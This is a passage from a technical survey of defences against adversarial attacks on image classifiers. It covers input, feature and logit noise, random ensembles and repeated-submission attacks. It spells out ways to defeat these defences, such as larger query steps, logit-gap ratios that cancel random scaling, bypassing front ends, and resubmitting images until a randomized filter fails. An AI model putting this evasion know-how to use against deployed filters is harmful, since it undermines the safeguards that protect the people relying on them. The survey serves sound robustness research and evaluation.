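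When the defender adds noise to the picture, the noise in the score depends on the same slope as the signal. Let $\nu$ be the standard deviation of the input noise and $\mu$ the attacker's step size, and suppose that the margin is linear near the picture and the attacker's direction is Gaussian. The slope then cancels, and an average of $M$ answers per point gives the wrong sign with probability

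$$\frac1\pi\arctan\!\Big(\frac{\sqrt2\,\nu}{\mu\sqrt M}\Big).$$

| Noise relative to step, ν/μ | One answer | Average of 10 | Average of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 13% | 4% |
| 20 | 49% | 46% | 39% |

In the last row, a single answer is hardly better than a coin toss, and averaging ten answers barely helps. An attacker in this position should take larger steps.

### Small noise on the input

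Byun and colleagues' defence adds Gaussian noise to every image before classifying it, which takes one line of code and no retraining. With a standard deviation of 0.01, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.3% to 90.6% for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.1% to 75.5% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table gives attack success rates on 250 ImageNet images after 20,000 queries, with a Euclidean perturbation budget of 5.

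| Attack | What it sees | No defence | Noise 0.001 | Noise 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | labels | 88.0% | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 99.6% | 32.4% | 8.4% |
| GeoDA | labels | 72.0% | 9.2% | 7.6% |
| SimBA | scores | 74.4% | 50.4% | 10.0% |
| SimBA-DCT | scores | 95.2% | 68.4% | 10.4% |
| Bandit | scores | 98.4% | 8.4% | 16.4% |

Random resizing and padding, which offered no protection against white-box EOT, also did fairly well here, with an average success rate of 22.5%.

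Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the same kind of noise and were less optimistic about small amounts of it. They show that what matters is the ratio $\nu/\mu$. For gradient estimation, their bound on the number of queries grows in proportion to

$$\Big(\frac{\nu}{\mu}+\frac{\sqrt2}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

If the noise is as large as the step, the bound is about six times what it would be without noise. If the noise is 20 times the step, the bound is more than 800 times as large. This is an upper bound on the queries required, so the attacker may need fewer. The result for random search is also an upper limit, in this case on how often the noise misleads the attack. Neither theorem guarantees the defender any protection, though the experiments follow the predicted pattern.

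An attacker can raise the step $\mu$ as easily as a defender can raise the noise $\nu$. NES succeeded almost every time on CIFAR-10 when both were 0.01, and Qin and colleagues say that earlier work, including Byun and colleagues', overestimated how well small noise defends because it did not consider larger steps. But steps can also be too large, and on ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%.

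The defender therefore needs more noise than an ordinary network tolerates. Qin and colleagues either fine-tuned the network on noisy images or started from an adversarially trained one, and raised the noise from 0.02 to 0.05. For each attack, they chose the best step size and the best number of repeats (1, 5 or 10). The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network, with 10,000 queries and a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. The last column gives the most successful of seven attacks.

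| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.6% | 99.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Noise 0.02 | 93.6% | 95.0% | 52.2% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| Fine-tuning and noise 0.05 | 92.4% | 48.4% | 15.9% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19.3% | 37.7% | 50.1% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training and noise 0.05 | 87.4% | 15.8% | 10.9% | 27.0% | 27.0% |

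Adding noise of 0.02 to an ordinary network lowered clean accuracy by three points and stopped the strongest attack on only 5% of pictures. The last column is the relevant one because an attacker can choose the attack, and the Bandit column alone makes the noise look more useful than it is. Against the strongest attack, adversarial training without noise did better than fine-tuning with noise. Combining adversarial training with noise halved that attack's success rate and lowered clean accuracy by another two points. On ImageNet, the strongest attack still succeeded on 61.4% of pictures against the combination, compared with 84.1% against adversarial training alone.

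These results look much worse for the defender than those of Byun and colleagues, partly because the tests allow different perturbations. On a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image, a maximum-norm budget of 0.05 permits a perturbation with a Euclidean length of up to 19.4, nearly four times the budget of 5 in the earlier test. Byun and colleagues also did not test Square, which was the strongest attack on ImageNet.

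### Noise inside the network

Adding noise to the values inside the network gives the defender another choice, namely which layer to disturb. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, showed that the noise misleads a score-based attack more often when

$$\frac{\nu\,\|\nabla_h L\|}{\mu\,\|\nabla_x L\|}$$

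is large. Here $\nabla_h L$ is the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the disturbed layer and $\nabla_x L$ is its gradient with respect to the picture. For noise on the picture itself, the two gradients are equal and the ratio is again $\nu/\mu$. A layer with large gradients amplifies the noise, but this also endangers correct answers on clean pictures. The best layer is one where the gradients are large mainly for pictures that the network classifies with a wide margin. In their measurements on a VGG19 network, deeper layers gave more protection than the input for the same loss of clean accuracy. The ratio also rose as a picture moved towards an adversarial example, so the noise got in the way more as the attack progressed.

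They set the noise so that input and feature noise lowered clean accuracy by the same amount, then ran the Square attack with 10,000 queries. The figures below are robust accuracies at noise levels that lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

| Dataset and network | No defence | Input noise | Feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.1% | 48.8% | 52.8% |
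| ImageNet, VGG19 | 0.0% | 17.8% | 22.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 39.8% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, DeiT (a vision transformer) | 0.0% | 66.0% | 69.0% |

Whether noise is added to the input image or to the features in the inner layers matters less than which network is used, except for VGG19 on CIFAR-10. The advantage of feature noise reverses under some label-only attacks. Under SignFlip, for example, VGG19 on CIFAR-10 kept 86.0% accuracy with input noise, 76.5% with feature noise and 6.4% without a defence.

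The protection depends strongly on the perturbation budget. SignHunter always probes with the whole budget, so a larger budget also means a larger step. With 1,000 queries, raising the budget from 0.05 to 0.1 cut VGG19's accuracy from 43.2% to 7.9% with feature noise, and from 22.7% to 1.2% with input noise.

### Averaging repeated answers

The query version of EOT sends the same picture $M$ times and averages the scores or takes the most frequent label. Byun and colleagues argued that even unlimited averaging leaves an error, because the average score of a noisy picture differs from the score of the picture without noise. For the function $F(x)=\|x\|^2$ with $d$ input values, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ raises the average by $d\sigma^2$, which can be large. But this increase is the same at every point, so it doesn't change the difference between two points, and the attack uses only that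 difference. As in white-box EOT, the attacker has to fool the noisy classifier, so the classifier's average output is a sensible target.

The stronger objection is the number of queries. A fixed budget of $Q$ queries allows $Q/(2M)$ directions, each measured with $M$ repeats at both points. For a margin that is linear near the picture, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is then proportional to

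$$\frac{1}{Q}\Big(M+\frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2}\Big).$$

Repeating a query never helps an attack that averages over directions. Averaging already cancels the noise, so it is better to use the queries to test new directions. Repeats do help random search, because it makes a decision after every comparison and repeats make each decision more reliable.

Measurements by Nguyen and colleagues fit this well. The table gives robust accuracy for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 under 10,000 queries in every case.

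| Attack | Input noise, one answer | Input noise, average of 10 | Feature noise, one answer | Feature noise, average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunter | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Averaging removed most of the protection against Square without any extra queries, but it made NES weaker. Anyone who tested averaging only with NES would have wrongly concluded that repeated queries are no threat.

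Qin and colleagues found a similar split on ImageNet. With 10,000 queries in total, averaging ten answers raised Square's success rate from 64.7% to 82.9%, while that of NES fell slightly, from 23.8% to 21.9%. The split between search attacks and gradient-estimating attacks has exceptions. Bandit gained from averaging although it estimates gradients, and ECO, a search attack, lost. For NES, the step size mattered far more than averaging. In the averaging test on CIFAR-10, the noise (0.02) was 20 times the step (0.001), and averaging ten answers raised the success rate only from 51.6% to 55.7%. With a tuned step, Qin and colleagues got the 95.0% in the earlier table, although the two tests may have used different networks. Their conclusion that averaging has only a limited effect is therefore based partly on an attack with a badly chosen step.

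Label-only attacks need many more repeats. If a point lies past the boundary by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, measured perpendicular to the boundary, a single noisy answer gives that side's label with probability 0.54. A majority vote needs about 420 answers to be right 95% of the time. Byun and colleagues tested HopSkipJump with up to 20 repeats on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack's success rate against noise of 0.01, by total number of queries.

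| Total queries | One answer | Vote over 5 | Vote over 10 | Vote over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 22.7% | 18.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 29.0% | 29.3% | 27.3% | – |
| 100,000 | 30.1% | – | 34.9% | 34.0% |
| 200,000 | 31.0% | – | – | 46.6% |

They pointed out that voting did worse than single answers for the same number of queries. This is true at 10,000 queries, but voting did better at 100,000. The attack had almost stopped improving with single answers, while its success rate was still rising with 20 votes. Even so, its success rate after 200,000 queries was only about half the 89.2% it reached against the undefended network with 10,000. Small noise is therefore a real obstacle to an attacker who uses this method and pays per query.

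Some of the other adaptive attacks look poorly tuned. On ImageNet, the Bandit attack succeeded on 16.4% of images with 20,000 single queries, but on only 9.2% with 200,000 queries and ten repeats.

### Drawing a different model for each query

A randomized ensemble gives inconsistent answers because its members disagree. Suppose two equally likely networks give margins of 0.60 and 0.70 for the same picture. A single answer then has a standard deviation of 0.05. With the signal of 0.005 from the earlier example, an attacker must average 800 answers at each of the two points, or 1,600 queries per direction, to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.

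But averaging discards information the attacker can use. The answers take only two values, and after a small step they will be close to 0.595 and 0.695, so the attacker can tell which network gave each one. Seeing both values takes an average of three queries per point, so the attacker can measure the change in both networks exactly with an average of six queries, instead of the 1,600 needed for averaging. The attacker can then estimate each network's gradient separately and look for a perturbation that fools both.

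This shortcut requires precise scores and few members. It fails if the service returns only labels, rounds the scores heavily, or also adds noise to each picture. Switching between a few models therefore protects less than the spread of their scores suggests, and an evaluation that tests only averaging attacks can badly overstate the protection.

A defender can also draw a random team for each query and combine its members' scores. Averaging within the team makes the answers more accurate but reduces the noise. If the defender draws three of ten networks whose scores have the same standard deviation of 0.05, the team's average has a standard deviation of about 0.025. The attacker then needs about 415 queries per direction instead of 1,600, but with 120 possible teams, it is harder to tell which one answered. If all ten networks vote every time, the answers are no longer random, and two queries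 per direction are enough again.

A secret key makes queries harder to use only if it leads to a fresh draw for each query. A defender might use a key to determine how each member of the ensemble processes a picture, and let all the members vote. If the key stays the same, the same picture always gets the same answer, so the attacker can search as usual without knowing the key.

### Random scaling of the scores

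Input and feature noise sometimes change the predicted label of a clean picture. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, avoid this by multiplying all the logits by one random positive number $m$, drawn anew for each query. This preserves the order of the classes, and therefore accuracy, but the margin varies randomly. They draw $m$ uniformly, either between 0.5 and 10 or between 0.5 and 1,000.

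The table gives the success rate of Square against a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 0.05. The attack ran for up to 1,000 rounds, so averaging ten answers per round took up to 10,000 queries.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost | One answer | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise 0.01 | 0.8 points | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Input noise 0.02 | 3.4 points | 57.0% | 67.2% | 74.2% |
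| Feature noise | 0.6 points | 58.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.4 points | 56.5% | 66.4% | 69.9% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 40.5% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| Scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

Random scaling did best in every column, and averaging helped the attacker least against the wide range. On ImageNet, the wide range cut Square's success rate from 100% without a defence to 48.5%. Square's successful attacks took 14 queries on average, down from 74. This suggests that most of the remaining successes came from its opening guesses and that later answers did little to improve the attack.

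Success rates varied between samples. In the main test, which used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed 10,000 queries, Square succeeded on 43.1% with the wide range. In a separate test on all 10,000 test images, with the same network, perturbation budget and query budget, it succeeded on 53.0%. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

An attacker could also do better than averaging by minimizing a ratio of logit gaps instead of the margin. Suppose the true logits of the top three classes are 4, 3 and 1. If $m=7$, the attacker sees 28, 21 and 7. The gap between the first two is 7 and the gap between the first and third is 21, so their ratio is 1/3, the same as for the true logits, because the unknown $m$ cancels out. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the runner-up's logit equals the correct class's, and the attacker would need only one answer per point to compute it.

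If the service returns probabilities, their logarithms give the same ratio, because the proof that scaling preserves the order of the classes rests on

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'}=\Big(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\Big)^m .$$

With a very large $m$, the smaller probabilities may round to zero and hide it. But Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, where this rounding does not occur. Their adaptive attack averages answers and does not use the ratio, so the last two rows of the table are weak evidence about an attacker who knows how the defence works.

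The paper reports two further limits. The defence does not stop label-only attacks, because it never changes a label. It also makes the scores less reliable as measures of confidence, raising the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7 percentage points to between 4.0 and 4.5.

### Misleading scores without randomness

If averaging can remove randomness, a defender might prefer scores that are wrong in the same way every time. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, reshapes the scores so that the attacker's loss rises and falls in waves, which traps an attack that always tries to lower the loss. Dashtbani and colleagues broke it with the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever it has made no progress for several rounds. This raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 45.8% to 81.4%, but increased the number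 of queries per success from 115 to about 2,900.

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) proposed a deterministic defence that uses the network's own derivatives. For each query, it computes the direction in which the true margin falls fastest, then changes the returned probabilities to indicate a different direction while keeping the winning label. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Square succeeded on 30.7% of pictures against this defence, compared with 43.4% for AAA, 47.3% for random scaling and 80.5% for input noise. On ImageNet with a vision transformer, AAA did better, at 26.7% compared with 33.8% for the new defence.

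The theory behind the defence works best when the suggested direction is more than 90 degrees from the true one, so that following it raises the margin. The measured angles were smaller, averaging between 25 and 28 degrees during attacks on CIFAR-10 images and ranging from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees on ImageNet. A small step at 50 degrees from the best direction still makes 64% of the best possible progress, so the angles alone do not explain why the attacks failed so often.

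Javeri and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks on the vision transformer. Averaging ten answers succeeded on 24.0% of pictures, and Pendulum on 30.1%. They reported the higher figure as the worst case and compared it with 36.2% for random scaling and 40.5% for AAA. But averaging cannot help against a deterministic defence, because repeated queries return the same answer and nine of every ten are wasted. Both attacks also did worse than the ordinary Square attack, which had succeeded on 33.8%. The worst case is therefore at least 33.8%, which reduces the lead over random scaling from about six percentage points to about two. A convincing test would need an attack that models how the defence distorts the scores, as Pendulum does for AAA.

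The defence also changes the class probabilities more than its rivals do. For ImageNet pictures, the absolute changes added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random scaling and 0.11 for input noise. The 0.58 exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, which may be because a later step rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

### Examples made on a substitute model

None of these defences stops an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on a substitute network and sends only the finished examples. Such an attacker learns nothing from the defended classifier's answers, so making them noisy does not help. Random scaling and gradient confusion leave every label unchanged, so an example that fools the undefended network always fools the defended one. Small input noise can occasionally restore the correct label, but it is deliberately too weak to change many labels.

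Byun and colleagues said they did not expect their noise to work against transferred examples. Qin and colleagues excluded transfer attacks because they usually require the target's training data, which an outside attacker would rarely have, and Nguyen and colleagues left them for future work. These defences therefore assume that the attacker has no useful substitute for the target network. That assumption often fails for common tasks such as recognizing everyday objects, where anyone can download a trained network.

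An attacker can also combine a substitute with queries. The Subspace attack uses gradients from local networks to find promising directions and queries to choose among them. Byun and colleagues ran it on ImageNet with two small ResNets as substitutes. Against noise of 0.01, it succeeded on 61.2% of pictures within 5,000 queries, whereas none of the six attacks without a substitute exceeded 16.4% within 20,000. The Subspace attack used a maximum-norm budget, so the figures are not strictly comparable. With adversarial training alone, the attack succeeded on 81.6% of pictures, and adding the noise reduced this to 42.4%. More than half of those successes were pictures that the defended network misclassified before any attack. Without them, the success rate was 16.4%.

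## A random ensemble that passed a standard test suite

AutoAttack, the suite behind the RobustBench ranking, includes a query-based attack to catch defences whose gradients mislead its other attacks. Drawing a different ensemble member for each query hinders query-based attacks, so an ensemble that does this and also has misleading gradients might pass the whole suite. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) built classifiers of this kind in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*. The classifiers scored about as well as the best RobustBench entries, although an attack designed for them succeeded almost every time. Boytsov and colleagues presented them to document how badly an automatic test can fail, not as a defence.

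### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that testers would not have to tune anything. It runs four attacks and counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on the usual loss. This version of PGD starts with steps of twice the budget, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point so far.
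- Auto-PGD on a different loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which follows gradients to find the smallest change that alters the label.
- Square, the random search that sees only scores, with 5,000 queries.

The second loss is there because the usual one can fail when a network is very confident. If the probability of the correct label rounds to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. In its basic form, the replacement for a correctly classified picture is

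$$-\frac{z_y-z_2}{z_y-z_3},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's logit and $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the next two. This is the ratio that also cancels random scaling of the logits, so the overall size of the logits does not affect it.

For 48 of the 49 deterministic models tested, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

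Croce and Hein changed the procedure for randomized defences so that Auto-PGD used EOT, averaging 20 gradients at every step, and Square accepted a change only if it lowered the average of 20 runs. They left out FAB because it stops so close to the boundary that the next random draw often restores the correct label. In each of nine tests of published randomized defences, accuracy was lower than originally claimed, in one case 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

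AutoAttack's ready-made version for random classifiers is narrower. Boytsov and colleagues describe it as Auto-PGD with 20 gradients per step and one restart, without the Square attack. A tester who runs the standard version on a random classifier gets only a warning that is easy to miss.

### A front end that hardly changes the picture

Boytsov and colleagues put a small network in front of an existing classifier. This front end, a design called DnCNN that other researchers had developed for removing noise from pictures, consists of convolution layers and a skip connection. The layers compute a correction $c(x)$, and the skip connection carries the original picture past them, so the output is

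$$f(x)=x+c(x).$$

The classifier $h$ then labels $f(x)$. Every part of this chain is differentiable, and skip connections normally help gradients to pass through a network.

Unusually, the adversarial training adjusted only the front end and left the classifier frozen. It also ran for at most one pass through the data, with a learning rate of about one millionth, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR usually takes dozens of passes. Afterwards, the front end barely altered pictures, and accuracy on clean ones stayed the same.

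Standard PGD nevertheless failed to break the defence. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced an undefended ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy, but the same network with a front end had 88%.

A small correction can still ruin the gradient, because its slope can be large even where its value is tiny. By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\big(I+J_c(x)\big)^\top\,\nabla h(f(x)),$$

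where $J_c$ is the matrix of derivatives of the correction. Take a picture with a single pixel value and the correction $c(x)=0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. It never changes the value by more than 0.001, but its derivative swings between −10 and 10 and swamps the 1 that comes from the skip connection. The computed slope then keeps reversing over minute distances.

Boytsov and colleagues attribute the failure to gradient masking but do not identify the exact mechanism. Their measurements fit this explanation. No gradient was infinite or undefined, but the extreme values were one or two orders of magnitude more extreme with the front end than without it.

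Adversarial training can produce such a front end because it minimises the loss on the examples that PGD finds. A network can lower this loss by becoming robust or by making PGD find weak adversarial examples. With a frozen classifier and so little training, the second was probably easier.

The front end is also easy to bypass. Since $f(x)$ is nearly equal to $x$, an attacker can ignore the front end and follow the gradient of the classifier alone. This is BPDA with the identity as the approximation, and it reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy from 88% to 0%.

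An evaluator who knew nothing about the front end would still have had two warning signs. The front-end models' accuracy stayed above zero even when the attacker could change pixels without limit, and Square lowered accuracy far more than the gradient attacks did.

### Which attack each part stops

Boytsov and colleagues combined three models and selected one at random for every prediction and every gradient computation. This random selection removed the second warning. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. The second-to-last column shows PGD with gradients estimated from the scores, and the last column shows the attack that bypasses the front end.

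| Classifier | No attack | PGD | Square | PGD, estimated gradients | PGD, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | 3% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 92% | 2% | 76% | 66% | – |
| Random choice of three with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 64% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but does nothing against Square. Choosing a member at random hardly slows PGD, even when the attack uses one draw per step, but it stops Square because the scores that Square compares now come from different members. The random ensemble with front ends kept 70% accuracy against Auto-PGD with EOT followed by Square.

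The 74% accuracy under the Square attack is weak evidence that the ensemble resists query-based attacks, because Boytsov and colleagues do not describe averaging its answers to repeated queries. An attacker who receives exact scores could also work out which of the three members had answered.

The ImageNet results show that the members have to differ. Without front ends, choosing at random among three ResNet-18s kept 2% under the Square attack and 23% under estimated gradients, the same as a single network. Three copies of one downloaded network would give this result, though the paper does not say that the three were copies. With front ends, the ensemble kept 48% under Square.

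The best ensembles used vision transformers. The table lists their scores next to the highest RobustBench scores that Boytsov and colleagues cite, including those of models trained on extra data.

| Dataset and budget | Clean pictures | AutoAttack | Bypass attack | Best on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 96% | 74% | 1% | 71.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 86% | 54% | 3% | 42.7% |
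| ImageNet, 4/255 | 82% | 63% | 0% | 59.6% |

(A summary table in the same paper gives 5% instead of 1% for the CIFAR-10 bypass attack.)

"AutoAttack" in this table means the software's version for random classifiers, with the Square attack added. It ran on 500 randomly selected images from each CIFAR dataset and 200 from ImageNet. The 99% confidence intervals are about ±5 points on CIFAR-10 and ±9 on ImageNet, so the ensembles' leads on those two datasets could be due to chance. RobustBench would not have listed the ensembles, because it excludes random classifiers.

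Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built three ensembles without front ends, each from a ResNet, a wide ResNet and a vision transformer. The networks in each ensemble were adversarially trained with the same budget.

| Training budget | Average member, PGD | Ensemble, PGD | Ensemble, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30% | 64% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 47% | 67% | 42% |
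| 8/255 | 52% | 64% | 47% |

Plain PGD greatly overstated the robustness of all three ensembles. AutoAttack, which averaged gradients, reduced each ensemble's accuracy to slightly below its members' average accuracy under PGD. Boytsov and colleagues attribute plain PGD's success against the earlier ensemble of three ResNet-18s to the members' shared architecture. But those networks had only ordinary training, so the two experiments differ in more than architecture.

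### The 90.8% result and its adaptive counterpart

The study's most striking figure, 90.8% under AutoAttack, comes from a different set of models, whose backbones (the classifiers behind the front ends) had already been adversarially trained. The abstract of the revised version says the ensemble achieved this under "the full AutoAttack", but the detailed results are for Auto-PGD with EOT followed by Square, without FAB, on 500 CIFAR-10 images.

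Adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to "virtually zero" only for the ensembles with ordinary backbones. The 90.8% ensemble had 18.2% accuracy under a different adaptive attack, which used Auto-PGD to generate examples against the backbone alone and then tested them on the complete classifier. The table gives all the results for an attack budget of 8/255.

| Backbone's training budget | One model, gradient attacks | One model, Square added | One model, adaptive | Ensemble, AutoAttack | Ensemble, adaptive |
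|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

AutoAttack ranks these three ensembles in the reverse of their order under the adaptive attack, so the one with the weakest adversarial training looks the most robust when it is actually the least. Even the adaptive figures are upper bounds on robustness, because a transferred example is rarely the most damaging one.

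Boytsov and colleagues give 99% confidence intervals of ±2.5 points for the 90.8% and ±3.6 for the 18.2%. For 500 pictures, the usual formula gives

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.908\times0.092}{500}}\approx 2.5\text{ points},$$

which is a 95% interval. A 99% interval would be ±3.3. Nothing depends on this error when the two results are more than 70 points apart. The interval allows only for the choice of pictures, and no sample size would have corrected for an attack that followed the wrong gradients.

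### Scoring answers that change

A tester who has an adversarial example for each picture still has to measure how often the random classifier gets them right. Suppose there are $n$ pictures and $R$ draws for each, and $p_x$ is the probability of a correct answer on picture $x$. The variance of the measured accuracy is

$$\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{Var}(p_x)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_x(1-p_x)]}{R}\Big).$$

If every $p_x$ is 0.5 and there are 500 pictures, the standard error is 2.2 points with one draw per picture and 0.5 points with 20. If the classifier is always right on half of the pictures and always wrong on the rest, the standard error is 2.2 points however many draws the tester makes, and only more pictures would reduce it.

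A worse error is to try several perturbations and count a picture as broken if any of them fools the classifier even once. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time on each of ten perturbations. If the tester scores each one once, on independent draws, the classifier is right on all ten with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The test would then report 35% robust accuracy, although none of these perturbations alone lowers accuracy below 90%. The tester should use one set of draws to select the perturbation and a new set to score it.

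AutoAttack's software chooses which perturbation to keep from a single evaluation of each picture. In *AutoAttackFix*, Liu, Liu and colleagues changed it to evaluate 20 times and keep the perturbation on which the classifier was least accurate, which raised the attack's success rate by up to ten percentage points.

Choosing between attacks by their average over several runs reduces the bias but does not remove it. In their tests of randomized defences, Croce and Hein chose the better attack for each picture by its average over five runs. If they also took the final score from those runs, it was somewhat too low. Suppose two attacks each leave 50% accuracy on every picture. Taking the lower of their two five-run averages for each picture would give 38% accuracy on average, and using 20-run averages would give 44%. Scoring the chosen attack on fresh runs would give the correct 50%.

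As with any EOT attack, the tester should also raise the number of draws per gradient until accuracy stops falling. Default settings can be far too low. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, runs Auto-PGD for ten steps by default, with one gradient per step.

More draws would probably not have revealed the problem with the front ends, because each member's gradient is misleading on its own and averaging does not correct it. Fixing the draw and attacking each member separately with the whole standard suite, including Square, does reveal it. The two single-model columns show how much this reveals under Square and the bypass attack.

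Single-member results also limit what the ensemble can achieve. For the weakest adversarial training, Square fooled one model on all but 41.0% of pictures. If the other members are about as vulnerable, the attacker can fool at least one of three on the remaining 59.0%, and the ensemble's robust accuracy is at most

$$41.0\%+\tfrac23\times59.0\%=80.3\%.$$

The reported 90.8% is therefore impossible, and the tester can find this out without knowing that the front end is the problem. The same check on the CIFAR-10 vision transformers gives a ceiling of 67%, below the reported 74%. This ceiling is still far above the true value, which is near zero. To get close to the true value, the attacker needs perturbations that fool several members at once. ARC looks for such perturbations, but it also follows gradients and would need to bypass the front ends first.

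### When the attacker can try again

All these scores assume that the attacker has one attempt. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter may be able to submit it again and again, and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt draws a new member independently and succeeds with probability $s$, at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-s)^N.$$

An attack with a 10% chance of success per attempt has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, 65% in ten and 88% in 20. Repeating the same input doesn't help against a deterministic classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

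Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker needs only the final label of each attempt, not gradients or scores.

They tested it on randomized smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture. One version drew new noise for every answer, and the other reused the same noise by resetting the random seed. The attacker didn't compute any perturbation and only resubmitted the test pictures. Accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew in the version with new noise, even when each answer was a vote over 100 copies, but stayed level in the version with fixed noise.

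The fixed version is at least as accurate on average, but not on every picture, contrary to what Lucas and colleagues state. If the fixed noise makes the classifier get a picture wrong, the classifier will get it wrong on every attempt.

Repeated attempts also undo the benefit of sampling from an ensemble. A perturbation that fools only one of three equally likely members succeeds one time in three on a single attempt, but has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The four ResNet-18 networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained with BARRE had 52.1% robust accuracy as a randomized ensemble, compared with 48.7% for the first network alone. The weakest of the four had 43.1%. An attacker can target that network and resubmit until the ensemble selects it, which takes four attempts on average if the networks are equally likely. The ensemble's accuracy then falls to 43.1% or less, below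 the first network's 48.7%.

### Removing the randomness

Lucas and colleagues recommend that defenders avoid randomness where they can, and that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version of it. Resetting the random seed before each prediction is usually enough to make a defence deterministic. They compared the random and deterministic versions of three defences under PGD. For randomized smoothing, the difference disappeared once each prediction combined about five noisy copies of the input. A defence that refines noisy images with an energy-based model behaved almost identically in both versions.

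The diffusion-based defence DiffPure kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with new noise every time. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of its robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness.

The jump from 67% to 83% also casts doubt on the higher figures. Suppose each of the two patterns alone has a risk of 0.33 and the defence is equally likely to use either. By the formula for two members, a joint risk of 0.17 requires

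$$p=0.33+0.33-2\times0.17=0.32.$$

On 32% of pictures, the attacker would be able to fool either pattern but not both with the same perturbation. The figure was about 6% for BARRE's networks, which were trained to complement each other. It is likelier that changing the pattern between runs disrupted the attack, so the 67% is probably closer to the true figure.

Fixing the seed removes randomized smoothing's mathematical guarantee, because an attacker who knows the noise can optimize against those particular copies. Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the noise hardly helped PGD, but a stronger attack might make better use of it. A fixed seed also removes the protection against query-based attackers, which is useful in an evaluation because Square then works as intended.

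A tester can also check a deterministic classifier by brute force, using what Lucas and colleagues call a subspace grid-sweep. The tester picks one to six directions in the space of pictures, classifies every point on a grid spanned by them, and runs PGD in the same subspace. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading.

They tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence with known gradient masking, and limited perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 0.5. A picture counts as vulnerable if at least one of the searches found an adversarial example for it, and the table gives the share of vulnerable pictures on which each search succeeded.

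| Classifier | Grid | PGD, one run | PGD, 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 91% |

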